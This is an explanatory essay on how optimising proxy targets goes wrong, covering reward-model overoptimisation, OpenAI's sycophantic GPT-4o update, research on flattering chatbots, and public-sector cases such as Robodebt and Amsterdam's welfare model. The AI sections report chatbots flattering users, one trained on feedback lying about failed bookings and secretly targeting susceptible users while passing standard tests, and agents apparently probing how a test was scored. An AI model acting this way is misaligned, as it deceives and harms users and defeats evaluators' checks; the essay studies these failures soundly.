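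The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. One of the two optimisation methods was best-of-n, in which a language model writes n answers and the software returns the one with the highest score. For this method the researchers found that

gold score = d(a − bd)

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the original model's usual answers, and a and b depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks at d = a/(2b). At twice that distance, the improvement is gone. Gao and colleagues worked out the formula from tests with up to 1,000 answers per question, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

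Larger reward models and more comparisons generally led to better gold scores. Independent, normally distributed noise, as in the call-script example, can't explain the fall in gold scores. The smaller models must therefore have made other kinds of error, which mattered more as optimisation continued.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar pattern in methods that train a chatbot directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It fits almost the same kind of curve to their results, using GPT-4's judgement of which answer was better in place of a gold score.

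In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of rating data to the formula. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and found that the achievable improvement grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted departure from the reference policy, equal to d² in the earlier formula. The smaller of log M and K limits the improvement. If log M is smaller, doubling the improvement requires quadrupling log M, so a company with 1,000 comparisons would need about a trillion. More ratings of the same kind therefore soon bring little benefit.

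All these experiments treat the judgments of the gold model or GPT-4 as correct. They show what can happen when a reward model copies its raters' preferences imperfectly, but a model that copied them perfectly would also reward flattery if the raters liked it.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains its chatbots on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) that its April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

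Before the release, OpenAI's usual offline tests, which check a model's answers to prepared questions, gave generally good results. A small number of users also tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company decided that the users' positive response outweighed the testers' unease.

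OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, the company could see that something was wrong. The chatbot was endorsing users' doubts, stoking their anger and urging them to act on impulse. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from earlier that week.

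The user trial was a poor check on the new training signal because it also relied partly on users' approval. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. If users reward flattery, a flattering model will do well in both training and the trial. Only the expert testers judged the model by something other than users' approval.

OpenAI is less certain about why the update made the model sycophantic than about what it changed, what it tested and when it withdrew the update. In its first account, OpenAI says it relied too much on short-term feedback and that the model became overly supportive as a result. In a second, more detailed account, it offers what it calls an early assessment. It believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably made the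 shift towards sycophancy larger. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so generally.

The explanation is plausible. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the older signals and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. The honest answer wins only if user ratings make up less than 37.5 per cent of the total weight. But in its accounts, OpenAI doesn't give the real weights, compare the model with a version trained without the thumbs signal, or report how many people acted on bad advice that weekend.

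OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before releases, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model first.

### Simulated users who reward bad answers

Six months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what could happen if a company trained a chatbot directly on user feedback (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They started with a small chatbot that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave its answers a thumbs up or down. The researchers retrained the chatbot on this feedback, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

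| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot did after training |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversations | Support for a harmful wish | Encouraged the wish |
| Booking travel | Not hearing that the booking had failed | Claimed success, or discouraged the user from booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | A pleasant experience after taking the risk | Left out the drawbacks |
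| Political questions | Agreement with their views | Agreed strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful answers appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only 2 per cent of users approve of harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not change. A trial that reports average satisfaction could also miss this kind of harm, because 98 per cent of users would get good answers.

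Two remedies worked only partly. Mixing safety examples into the training data made little difference in the therapy setting, even when they made up three quarters of the data. Filtering out harmful conversations with another model stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot then steered users away from booking at all, which is harder to notice.

These results don't show how often real users would reward such answers. The researchers wrote the rules for the simulated feedback, and they call the risky-choice setting unrealistic. But they cite work by Wen and colleagues in which chatbots trained on feedback misled human evaluators about factual and programming questions. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described a different kind of interest in scoring. It reported that the OpenAI agents behind a July attack on the AI company Hugging Face seemed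 to be trying mainly to understand how their test was scored.

### Advice about quarrels

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence about flattery and personal relationships. The researchers first gave 11 leading models more than 11,000 requests for advice and descriptions of people's behaviour. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than human advisers did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only cases where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of these cases.

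In three experiments, 2,405 Americans received advice that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Those with the flattering chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a 7-point scale than those with the critical one, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people imagined themselves in somebody else's quarrel.

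Participants also rated the flattering answers as better and said they were more likely to use that chatbot again. They didn't recognise the flattery as bias and considered both kinds of chatbot equally objective, according to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026). A company that trained on these ratings would reward the answers that made people less willing to apologise.

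However, the experiments used a disapproving chatbot for comparison, rather than a neutral one or none, so they can't show whether people would have behaved better if they had never asked for advice. They also measured what people said they would do, and relied on American judgements of what counts as bad behaviour.

Warning people doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a flattering chatbot about a quarrel. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner slightly reduced trust in the chatbot, but had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. The experiment can't rule out a small benefit, of up to about 0.2 standard deviations.

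*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) gives a more hopeful result for warnings. Simulated users who knew that a chatbot might flatter them developed seriously false beliefs much less often, though flattery still made the problem worse. These users adjusted their beliefs perfectly for what they knew, but the people who saw the banners apparently did not.

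### Confidence without evidence

A flattering chatbot can also mislead people through the evidence it chooses. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to work out a rule from sequences of three numbers, starting with 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all the numbers were even. Someone who guesses "numbers that go up by two" learns nothing from 8, 10, 12, because it fits both the guess and the real rule. The sequence 2, 8, 14 would show the guess is wrong.

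| How the chatbot behaved | Share of people who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Showed random even numbers | 29.5% |
| Showed sequences that contradicted the guess | 14.1% |
| Praised the user, with no instructions about sequences | 11.8% |
| Showed sequences that fitted the guess | 8.4% |
| Ordinary GPT-5.1 | 5.9% |

People using ordinary GPT-5.1 found the rule about as rarely as people using a chatbot instructed to confirm their guesses, and their confidence rose by a similar amount. Praise doesn't seem to have been the main problem, since more people found the rule with the chatbot that praised them than with the ordinary one. Random sequences helped people far more than either chatbot did.

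Batista and Griffiths also describe a 2025 study by Rathje and colleagues, in which short conversations with flattering chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and led them to rate themselves as more intelligent. But those chatbots had been instructed to flatter. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that standard models in the same study had no effect on political attitudes.

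### When flattering advice still helps

Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment is the main evidence against the view that sycophantic chatbots generally distort decisions. It covered 1,500 people and 30 tasks, such as dividing money between investments, forecasting the stock market and deciding how much to give to a stranger. People first said which way they were leaning. They then talked to either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic, or decided without one.

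The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic and gave 63 per cent more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Yet it moved people away from that leaning. The gap between the choices of people who started on opposite sides was 0.22 standard deviations smaller with the chatbot than without it. People also became 0.12 standard deviations more accurate in tasks with a right answer. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82 per cent expected the gap to grow.

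The chatbot probably helped because even one-sided advice included facts and objections that people hadn't considered. The more sycophantic version lost most of this benefit, leaving people about as far apart as those who had no chatbot.

This doesn't contradict the results about quarrels. People have less reason to defend a first guess about the stock market than their own behaviour towards a friend, and Cheng and colleagues had no group without a chatbot. The two studies seem to disagree more about what users want, since participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. But those participants were comparing a flattering chatbot with a more flattering one, while Cheng and colleagues' participants were comparing flattery with disapproval. People may well like flattery only in moderation. If so, training on their ratings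 would produce a moderately flattering chatbot, whose flattery would be harder to notice than that of the GPT-4o update.

The ordinary chatbot in the experiment was roughly as sycophantic as others on the market in 2026. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found a similar average level of sycophancy. They saw no clear trend towards more sycophancy in newer models.

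### Asking clinicians what a good answer is

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it had learned how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. In October 2025 it reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and other clinicians had helped define good answers, for example by writing ideal answers to people in distress and rating the chatbot's answers for safety. The target for these conversations therefore came partly from people who treat such patients, not only from what users liked.

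Clinicians also reviewed more than 1,800 answers to users with serious mental health problems. They found 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable answers from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. Any two clinicians agreed on whether an answer was desirable only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so their ratings are an imperfect measure too. OpenAI ran the evaluation itself and did not track what happened to the people who received the answers.

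## Which public and commercial failures were caused by the target?

Of four well-known failures, only Robodebt, an Australian debt-recovery scheme, clearly failed because of its target. Zillow, an American property company, lost money mainly because it forecast house prices badly. England's 2020 exam grades and Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model failed for several reasons, and how much the target contributed depends partly on how one describes it.

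### The perfect-prediction test

A target caused a failure if the harm would have remained even if the system had predicted or calculated that target perfectly. If the harm would have disappeared, the cause was poor prediction, poor data, or the people and rules around the system, such as managers' incentives or the lack of a way to appeal.

By this test, the target caused the harm in the hospital software that predicted costs, because perfect predictions would not have removed it. The same would be true of a benefits model that counts honest mistakes as fraud. But a perfect sepsis model would have caught the patients that Epic's first version missed, so the target did not cause that failure.

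The test shows only whether the target was enough to cause the harm by itself. An organisation can choose a bad target and also ignore complaints about it.

### Robodebt

The Australian government created Robodebt to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid since the 2010–11 financial year. The scheme used simple arithmetic rather than a trained model. It spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year, then compared the average with the income the person had reported while receiving benefits. It based debts on the difference, according to ANU Reporter, a magazine from the Australian National University.

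A hypothetical student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year. She claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and correctly reports that she earned nothing in them. Her average income over the year is $500 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above $150, the scheme will calculate that she was overpaid $175 in each fortnight she claimed. It will bill her $2,275, although she owes nothing.

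The arithmetic is correct, so by this test the target caused the harm. In the terms used earlier for hospital costs, the prediction error is zero and the whole $2,275 is measurement error. A system that perfectly calculated people's actual overpayments would have sent her no demand.

Averaging works if people earn the same amount all year. Professor Whiteford, who analysed the scheme for the public inquiry, writes in The Conversation that this is unlikely for many people without standard full-time jobs, and especially for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. He also found that averaging was inconsistent with social security policies that governments had developed since the 1980s.

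Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The government had many warnings while the scheme was running. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes several inquiries by oversight agencies and numerous tribunal decisions against income averaging. Whiteford raised the problem in 2017. The scheme had already drawn heavy public criticism by then, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's banking and insurance regulator.

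The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in July 2023 that the government's use of averaging did not produce accurate results. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's announcement of the report, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quoted its description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

The target explains the false debts, but not why officials kept issuing them for nearly three years after the criticism began. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, had expected to investigate how such an unreliable method became government policy. In her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she says she was startled by the many other ways the scheme had failed the public.

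### Zillow's home-buying business

Zillow started buying homes in 2018 to resell at a profit. To decide what to offer, it had to forecast each home's selling price several months ahead. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021).

Zillow wrote down about $304 million in the third quarter because it had paid more for homes than it now expected to get for them, according to its results, reproduced by ChartExchange (2021). It predicted another $240 million to $265 million of losses in the next quarter. In total, the home-buying business lost more than $380 million in the third quarter, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reports. Zillow closed that business and announced that it would cut 25% of its staff.

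Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said house prices had proved far harder to forecast than the company expected. If Zillow had known each home's eventual selling price, it would have offered less, and either made a profit or not bought the home. The harm therefore fails the test, because the fault was in the prediction rather than the target.

A company that buys homes to resell can lose money even if its forecasts are right on average. Suppose 200 homes will each resell for $300,000, and the software forecasts $320,000 for half of them and $280,000 for the rest. The company offers $10,000 less than each forecast. Owners who know roughly what their homes are worth will accept $310,000 and refuse $270,000. The company therefore buys 100 homes, all of which it has overvalued, and loses $1 million before any other costs. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, with the sellers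 selecting which homes the company buys. Barton blamed unpredictability in general, so his explanation doesn't show how much of Zillow's loss came from this selection.

Other problems would have remained even with perfect forecasts. Zillow said it lacked the capacity to resell homes quickly enough, which delayed some sales until the next quarter. The business also needed a lot of capital, according to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*.

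One warning sign was the market for homes under $250,000, which went from flat year on year in May to 23 per cent down in September (Fortune, 2021). Fortune also reports that Zillow blamed a shortage of renovation workers when it paused purchases two weeks before the closure. No public inquiry settled which explanation mattered more.

The test is also rather too lenient on Zillow's managers. They were right to want to know a home's price in six months' time, but they committed billions of dollars to a business that depended on predicting it. A target that nobody can predict well enough is a poor choice in practice, even though perfect predictions of it would be harmless.

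### England's 2020 exam grades

In March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's school exams because of the pandemic, so Ofqual, England's exams regulator, had to find another way to award grades. Its main aim was to give pupils the grades they would most likely have achieved in the exams. It also wanted to keep national standards in line with earlier years (Ofqual, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, 2020).

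Teachers submitted a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual's method predicted how many of each grade a school should get in that subject, based on the school's past results and any change in its pupils' earlier attainment. It then handed out those grades in the order of the teachers' ranking. In an invented class of 20, the result might look like this:

| | A* | A | B | C | D |
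|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grades the method predicts from past results | 0 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Grades this year's class would have earned in the exam | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 3 |

Even if the teachers have ranked everyone correctly, six of the 20 pupils get a grade lower than they would have earned. The best pupil can't get an A* because the method predicted none for the school.

Ofqual used a statistical procedure rather than machine learning. It compared 11 approaches, most of which involved fitting regression models, and preferred the one based on schools' past results because this predicted well and was easier for exam boards to apply consistently and to explain.

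Ofqual believed teachers were good at ranking pupils but too generous with grades. Using the teachers' grades would have raised the share of A* grades at A level, the exams pupils take at 18, from 7.7 to 13.9 per cent in one year. When Ofqual tested its own method on 2019 results, more than 90 per cent of predictions were within one grade in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. It considered this broadly comparable to the consistency of ordinary exam marking.

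Counting a prediction as accurate if it falls within one grade is lenient, because a single grade can decide whether someone gets a university place. The predictions for the invented class are 100 per cent accurate by that standard.

Pupils received their A-level results on 13 August. *Grading gaps in summer 2020* (Noden, Rutherford and colleagues, 2021) found that the calculated grade was lower than the teachers' grade in 39 per cent of entries and higher in about 2 per cent. One pupil in ten lost three or more grades in total across their subjects. Four days later, after a public outcry, Ofqual told exam boards to award the higher of the two grades. About 68 per cent of pupils went up in at least one subject.

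Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, later told MPs that Ofqual had first advised the government to hold socially distanced exams, according to The Independent's *‘Worst-case scenario’*. Ofqual had also warned that the public wouldn't support the grading system, according to BBC News' *Ofqual warned grades system would not win public support*. *The exams catastrophe* (Sherwood, 2020) reports that Parliament's Education Committee had questioned Ofqual's officials in June and published a report on the plans in July.

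If the target was the grade each pupil would have earned, perfect prediction would have prevented most of the harm. A strong pupil in a historically weak school would have received her A*. Many pupils would still have received lower grades than their teachers had suggested, but only because the teachers had been too optimistic. On this reading, the method failed because a school's past results don't contain enough information about its current pupils.

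If the target was a set of grades resembling the school's past results, a system could hit it perfectly and still deny the pupil her A*. Ofqual's stated aims support the first description, but its method could set individual grades only through the school's predicted results. The test can't be used to tell which description is correct.

Even perfect predictions might not have prevented all of the anger. Civil Service World's *A-Level row* reports that Taylor told MPs nothing could make up for the "feeling of unfairness" of getting a grade without sitting an exam. He also argued that a better algorithm would not have made the results much more acceptable, according to Research Live's *Using statistical models for exam results ‘impossible task', says Ofqual chair*. Pupils want a chance to earn their grades, and even a correct forecast doesn't give them one. Taylor had an obvious interest in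 saying that nobody could have done better, but evidence from the rest of the UK supports him. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland used different models in the same year and had to abandon theirs too.

The Office for Statistics Regulation's review, *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021), blamed no single part of the system. It found that the regulators had put too little emphasis on the models' uncertainty, and that few people had checked individual results before release. It also found that the public believed poorer pupils had lost out, although the regulators' analyses showed that attainment gaps had not widened. After accounting for schools and subjects, Noden and colleagues likewise found no evidence that poorer pupils were more likely to lose three grades.

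### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to decide which welfare applications its investigators should examine. Unlike Robodebt and the exam grades, it was a machine-learning model. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find mistakes in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and avoid bias. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

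Amsterdam's welfare fraud model was trained to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy". It learned this from 3,400 past investigations, using 15 facts such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that the city admitted its labels were open to subjective interpretation.

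The city tested the model before using it on anyone, and found it biased against applicants from migrant backgrounds. Lighthouse Reports, which analysed the model with the city's help, gives these figures for the first version:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
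| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model treated Dutch applicants worse by the third measure and non-Dutch applicants worse by the others. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It then changed how much weight each past case had in training until wrongful flags were about equally common among Western and non-Western applicants.

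By this point the city was confident in the model. The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in a public register of algorithms, said that the model was better than staff at identifying applications worth investigating and treated most groups more equally. The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's data protection officer had approved the project.

The Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients, called on the city to stop in March 2022. It argued that the model threatened people's rights and was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, warned that correcting the bias for one characteristic could leave it in place for people with a combination of characteristics, such as migrant women.

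In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, but was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed, with women 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The city ended the project that November, after spending roughly €500,000 on it, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

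A perfect prediction of the label would have prevented all of these problems, because nobody would have been wrongly flagged, equally or unequally. The test therefore points first to prediction and data as the causes. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of people.

The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56. For a rough calculation, suppose that score was the correct probability in data where half the cases merited investigation, so the odds were 0.56 to 0.44, or about 1.27 to 1. If only 7 in 100 ordinary applications merit investigation, multiplying those odds by 7/93 reduces them to about 0.1 to 1. An application right at the cut-off then has only about a 9 per cent chance of meriting investigation. Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off was too low and that raising it would have been easy. It found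 the reversed bias harder to explain, and with so few applications, chance may have contributed.

However, the test can't show whether the target was fair. The figures in the table imply that the label marked about 60 per cent of non-Dutch applicants and 47 per cent of Dutch ones as investigation-worthy. A model that predicted the label perfectly would have flagged the same shares. The difference might be defensible if non-Dutch applicants really made more mistakes. But if investigators had simply judged them more harshly, the model would have reproduced that prejudice, and checks against the same investigators' judgements would have shown no wrongful flags.

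The Participation Council and De Zwart disagreed with the city's goal, so even a perfect model would not have resolved their objections. The council's members opposed profiling applicants at all, and De Zwart asked why the city didn't build a model to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

After stopping the project, Amsterdam went back to relying on caseworkers, whose process wasn't fair either. The city's own analysis had found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants.

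### What case reports cannot establish

Case reports can't show how often proxies fail, because failures attract far more attention than successes. Suppose 1,000 public bodies each use a proxy, and 20 of the proxies fail badly. If journalists and inquiries examine all 20 failures and five of the successes, 80 per cent of the published cases will be failures, although only 2 per cent of the proxies failed. The actual failure rate could be much higher or lower than 2 per cent. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment service, notes that independent evaluations of deployed systems in employment and welfare are comparatively rare.

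Warnings are subject to the same bias. The people who objected to Robodebt and Smart Check now look far-sighted, but others may have objected just as confidently to systems that worked well, which don't prompt inquiries.

Investigators often can't know what would have happened otherwise. Noden and colleagues point out that no one can know whether a pupil's calculated grade or teacher's grade was closer to the result the pupil would have got in the exam, because the exam never took place. The clearest harm from the calculated grades is therefore the distress and disruption they caused, and it's much less clear how many of them were wrong.

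Much of the evidence comes from the organisations under scrutiny. Zillow's chief executive explained the company's losses to its investors. Privacy law prevented Amsterdam from sharing individual records, so city staff ran the journalists' tests and sent back totals. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had altered the figures, but the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

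Researchers could estimate a failure rate by picking systems at random from a public register and following them over time. They would have to collect the results themselves rather than rely on the register. Amsterdam last edited its register entry for Smart Check in September 2025, nearly two years after ending the project. The entry lists the model as out of use but still describes it as better than staff at judging applications.

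## What does domain knowledge add when a target is chosen?

Domain knowledge helps designers work out what a recorded outcome means, which they can't learn from a model's accuracy. A hotline worker may know, for example, that repeated reports about a child sometimes come from parents in a custody dispute, so the number of reports is a poor measure of danger. Experts are less useful for making predictions, because simple formulas usually do at least as well. Teams often choose a target from data they already have, and some favour a target that is easy to predict over one that measures the right thing.

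### How a car-loan project chose its target

Passi and Barocas followed one such choice from start to finish. One of them worked for six months in 2017 as a data scientist at a large American company. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan. Its project manager wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

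Staff disagreed about what quality meant. Some thought it depended on a person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They settled on whether a particular dealer would lend to the person, but few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved. The company did have approximate credit scores for about a tenth of its leads, so the team decided to predict those instead. Business analysts then contributed some trade knowledge, which was that people with scores above 500 had a much better chance of getting a loan. The target had now changed three times:

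lead quality → approval by a dealer → credit score → credit score above 500

The last target was hard to predict. Many scores were given as a range from 476 to 525, which includes people on both sides of the cutoff, and the models did little better than chance. Free tax data for each postal area didn't help. The team considered buying commercial credit data, but nobody could tell whether it would help without buying it first. The company halted the project two months later.

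The 500 rule simplified the task but also changed who would benefit. Under the earlier target, CarCorp would have sent each person to the dealer most likely to approve them, so someone with a score of 480 might still have found a loan. The 500 rule would have made that person a bad lead for every dealer. Passi and Barocas don't conclude that the earlier target was fairer, since a model trained on dealers' decisions would also have learned any prejudices the dealers had. The staff never debated the choice in these terms, and based it mostly on the available data, the cost and the models' accuracy.

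One analyst said afterwards that the models had failed because people with good credit have much the same history, while people have bad credit for thousands of reasons, such as divorce or gambling, that the company's records don't capture. If he was right, the team might have expected trouble as soon as it decided to sort people with poor credit into two groups.

### Validity against convenience

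Other teams also start from the data they have, as CarCorp's did. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care, about how they had chosen targets in past projects. The data scientists had weighed five criteria.

| Criterion | What the designer wants | An example of conflict with validity |
|---|---|---|
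| Validity | A label that captures the intended concept | – |
| Predictability | A label the model can predict accurately | A researcher replaced a heart outcome with a kidney outcome |
| Simplicity | A model that colleagues can understand and maintain | An analyst gave up a combined measure of students' engagement because colleagues distrusted it |
| Portability | A label that works in other places | A team used coarse data on animals' health so that its model would work in different clinics |
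| Resources | A label that costs little to obtain | A tutoring company used an early lesson as a measure of reading ability instead of giving more tests |

The data scientists were more flexible about validity than about accuracy. One would continue with a project only if the model's AUC was at least 0.7, but nobody had a similar cut-off for validity. Guerdan and colleagues think this is because accuracy comes as a single number, while judging validity takes several kinds of evidence.

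In the kidney example, the researcher chose a less valid target to get better predictions. The goal was to predict health complications from diabetes, starting with heart disease. When that proved hard to predict, the researcher switched to a measure of kidney function closely related to the blood markers the model already used as inputs. Predictions improved, but perhaps only because the inputs and the label measured nearly the same thing. The researcher accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a new method, and said it would matter more in a clinic.

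Other teams combined several outcomes into one label. A data scientist who wanted to measure students' work ethic predicted their school grades from their admissions test scores, then subtracted the predicted grades from the actual ones. If two students both have a grade average of 3.0, but their test scores predict 3.6 for the first and 2.6 for the second, their work-ethic scores are −0.6 and +0.4.

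This data scientist also taught first-year students, and noticed that those with low scores were more willing to copy homework. The scores also matched who later stayed and graduated. Both observations are some evidence for the label, but a student who works night shifts could also get disappointing grades and drop out without being lazy. Someone who knew the students' circumstances would be better able to tell which students were lazy.

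Knowledge of the field also helped people find faults that the data didn't reveal. One interviewee pointed out that a patient might spend twelve hours in an emergency department because it was crowded or short of staff, rather than because they were very ill. At an education company, a team trained an essay-marking model to do well on the most common measure of agreement with human markers. The model scored well on it but almost never gave the top mark of six. Some students submitted 30 or more versions of an essay trying for a perfect score, so the team switched to a measure that gave students some chance of getting one.

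A team working on animal health used experts more systematically. They wrote a rule for deciding from the records whether an animal had a disease, and a vet then read clinical notes to find animals the rule had misclassified. They revised the rule, for instance by adding a condition about white blood cells, and repeated the process 20 to 30 times. They accepted that about a tenth of cases would remain mislabelled.

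Sometimes the right response was to abandon the project. A health-care analyst wanted to flag patients at a general clinic who might have coeliac disease, and the first model predicted test results well. But doctors had ordered the test for people who already looked ill, so the data were a poor guide to the clinic's other patients. The team found no feasible remedy and stopped. The analyst later came across a biostatistical method designed for this kind of data, so the team may have given up for lack of statistical rather than medical knowledge.

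### Technical training is not enough

Designers with technical training may still find it hard to choose a target. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) reports a classroom exercise with 37 students who had all taken at least one machine learning course. After a 45-minute lecture on how design choices can cause harm, groups picked a field and described a prediction task in it. In the organ-transplant group, some students wanted to predict who would receive an organ, and others who should. A model can learn from hospital records who receives an organ, but who should receive one is a moral and medical judgement.

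The students had only half an hour, and the exercise had no comparison group of doctors or social workers, so it doesn't show that experts would have done better. But Black and colleagues also surveyed research on fairness in machine learning and found that most of it dealt with the modelling stage, while the choice of problem got little attention. They connect this with "Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work", a 2021 paper by Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues on how AI developers undervalue work on data.

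### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

In one case, designers dropped a target partly because front-line staff thought it picked out the wrong cases. Since August 2016, Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help its child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The tool gives each report a score from 1 to 20, based on county records about the children and adults involved.

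The first version combined two predictions about the next two years. One was whether the county would place the child outside the home, and the other was whether somebody would report the child again if the county did not investigate. Staff saw whichever score was higher. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, explain why the second version, introduced in late 2018, kept only the first prediction:

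- Repeated reports could reflect a custody dispute or several calls about the same issue.
- Black children were more over-represented among reports than at any later stage, so predicting reports tended to give them higher scores.
- Hotline staff increasingly felt that cases with high scores for repeat reports were not the ones to investigate.
- When the developers compared scores with hospital records of injuries, the repeat-report scores added nothing to the placement scores.

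The hospital records were independent evidence that the staff's impression was right and not just habit. Staff knowledge also affected the inputs. Hotline workers had always relied heavily on what the caller alleged, which the first version left out and the second version included.

The remaining target, court-ordered placement, is still disputed because it depends on what social workers and judges decide as well as on what happens to the child. Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledge that the model may therefore predict the system's response rather than the underlying danger. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services includes this objection in its *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019).

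To answer this question, the developers linked the scores to records from the hospital that most of the county's children use. The table compares the odds of a later hospital visit for children with high-risk scores and children with lower ones. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Reason for hospital visit | All children | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
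| Injury from abuse | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

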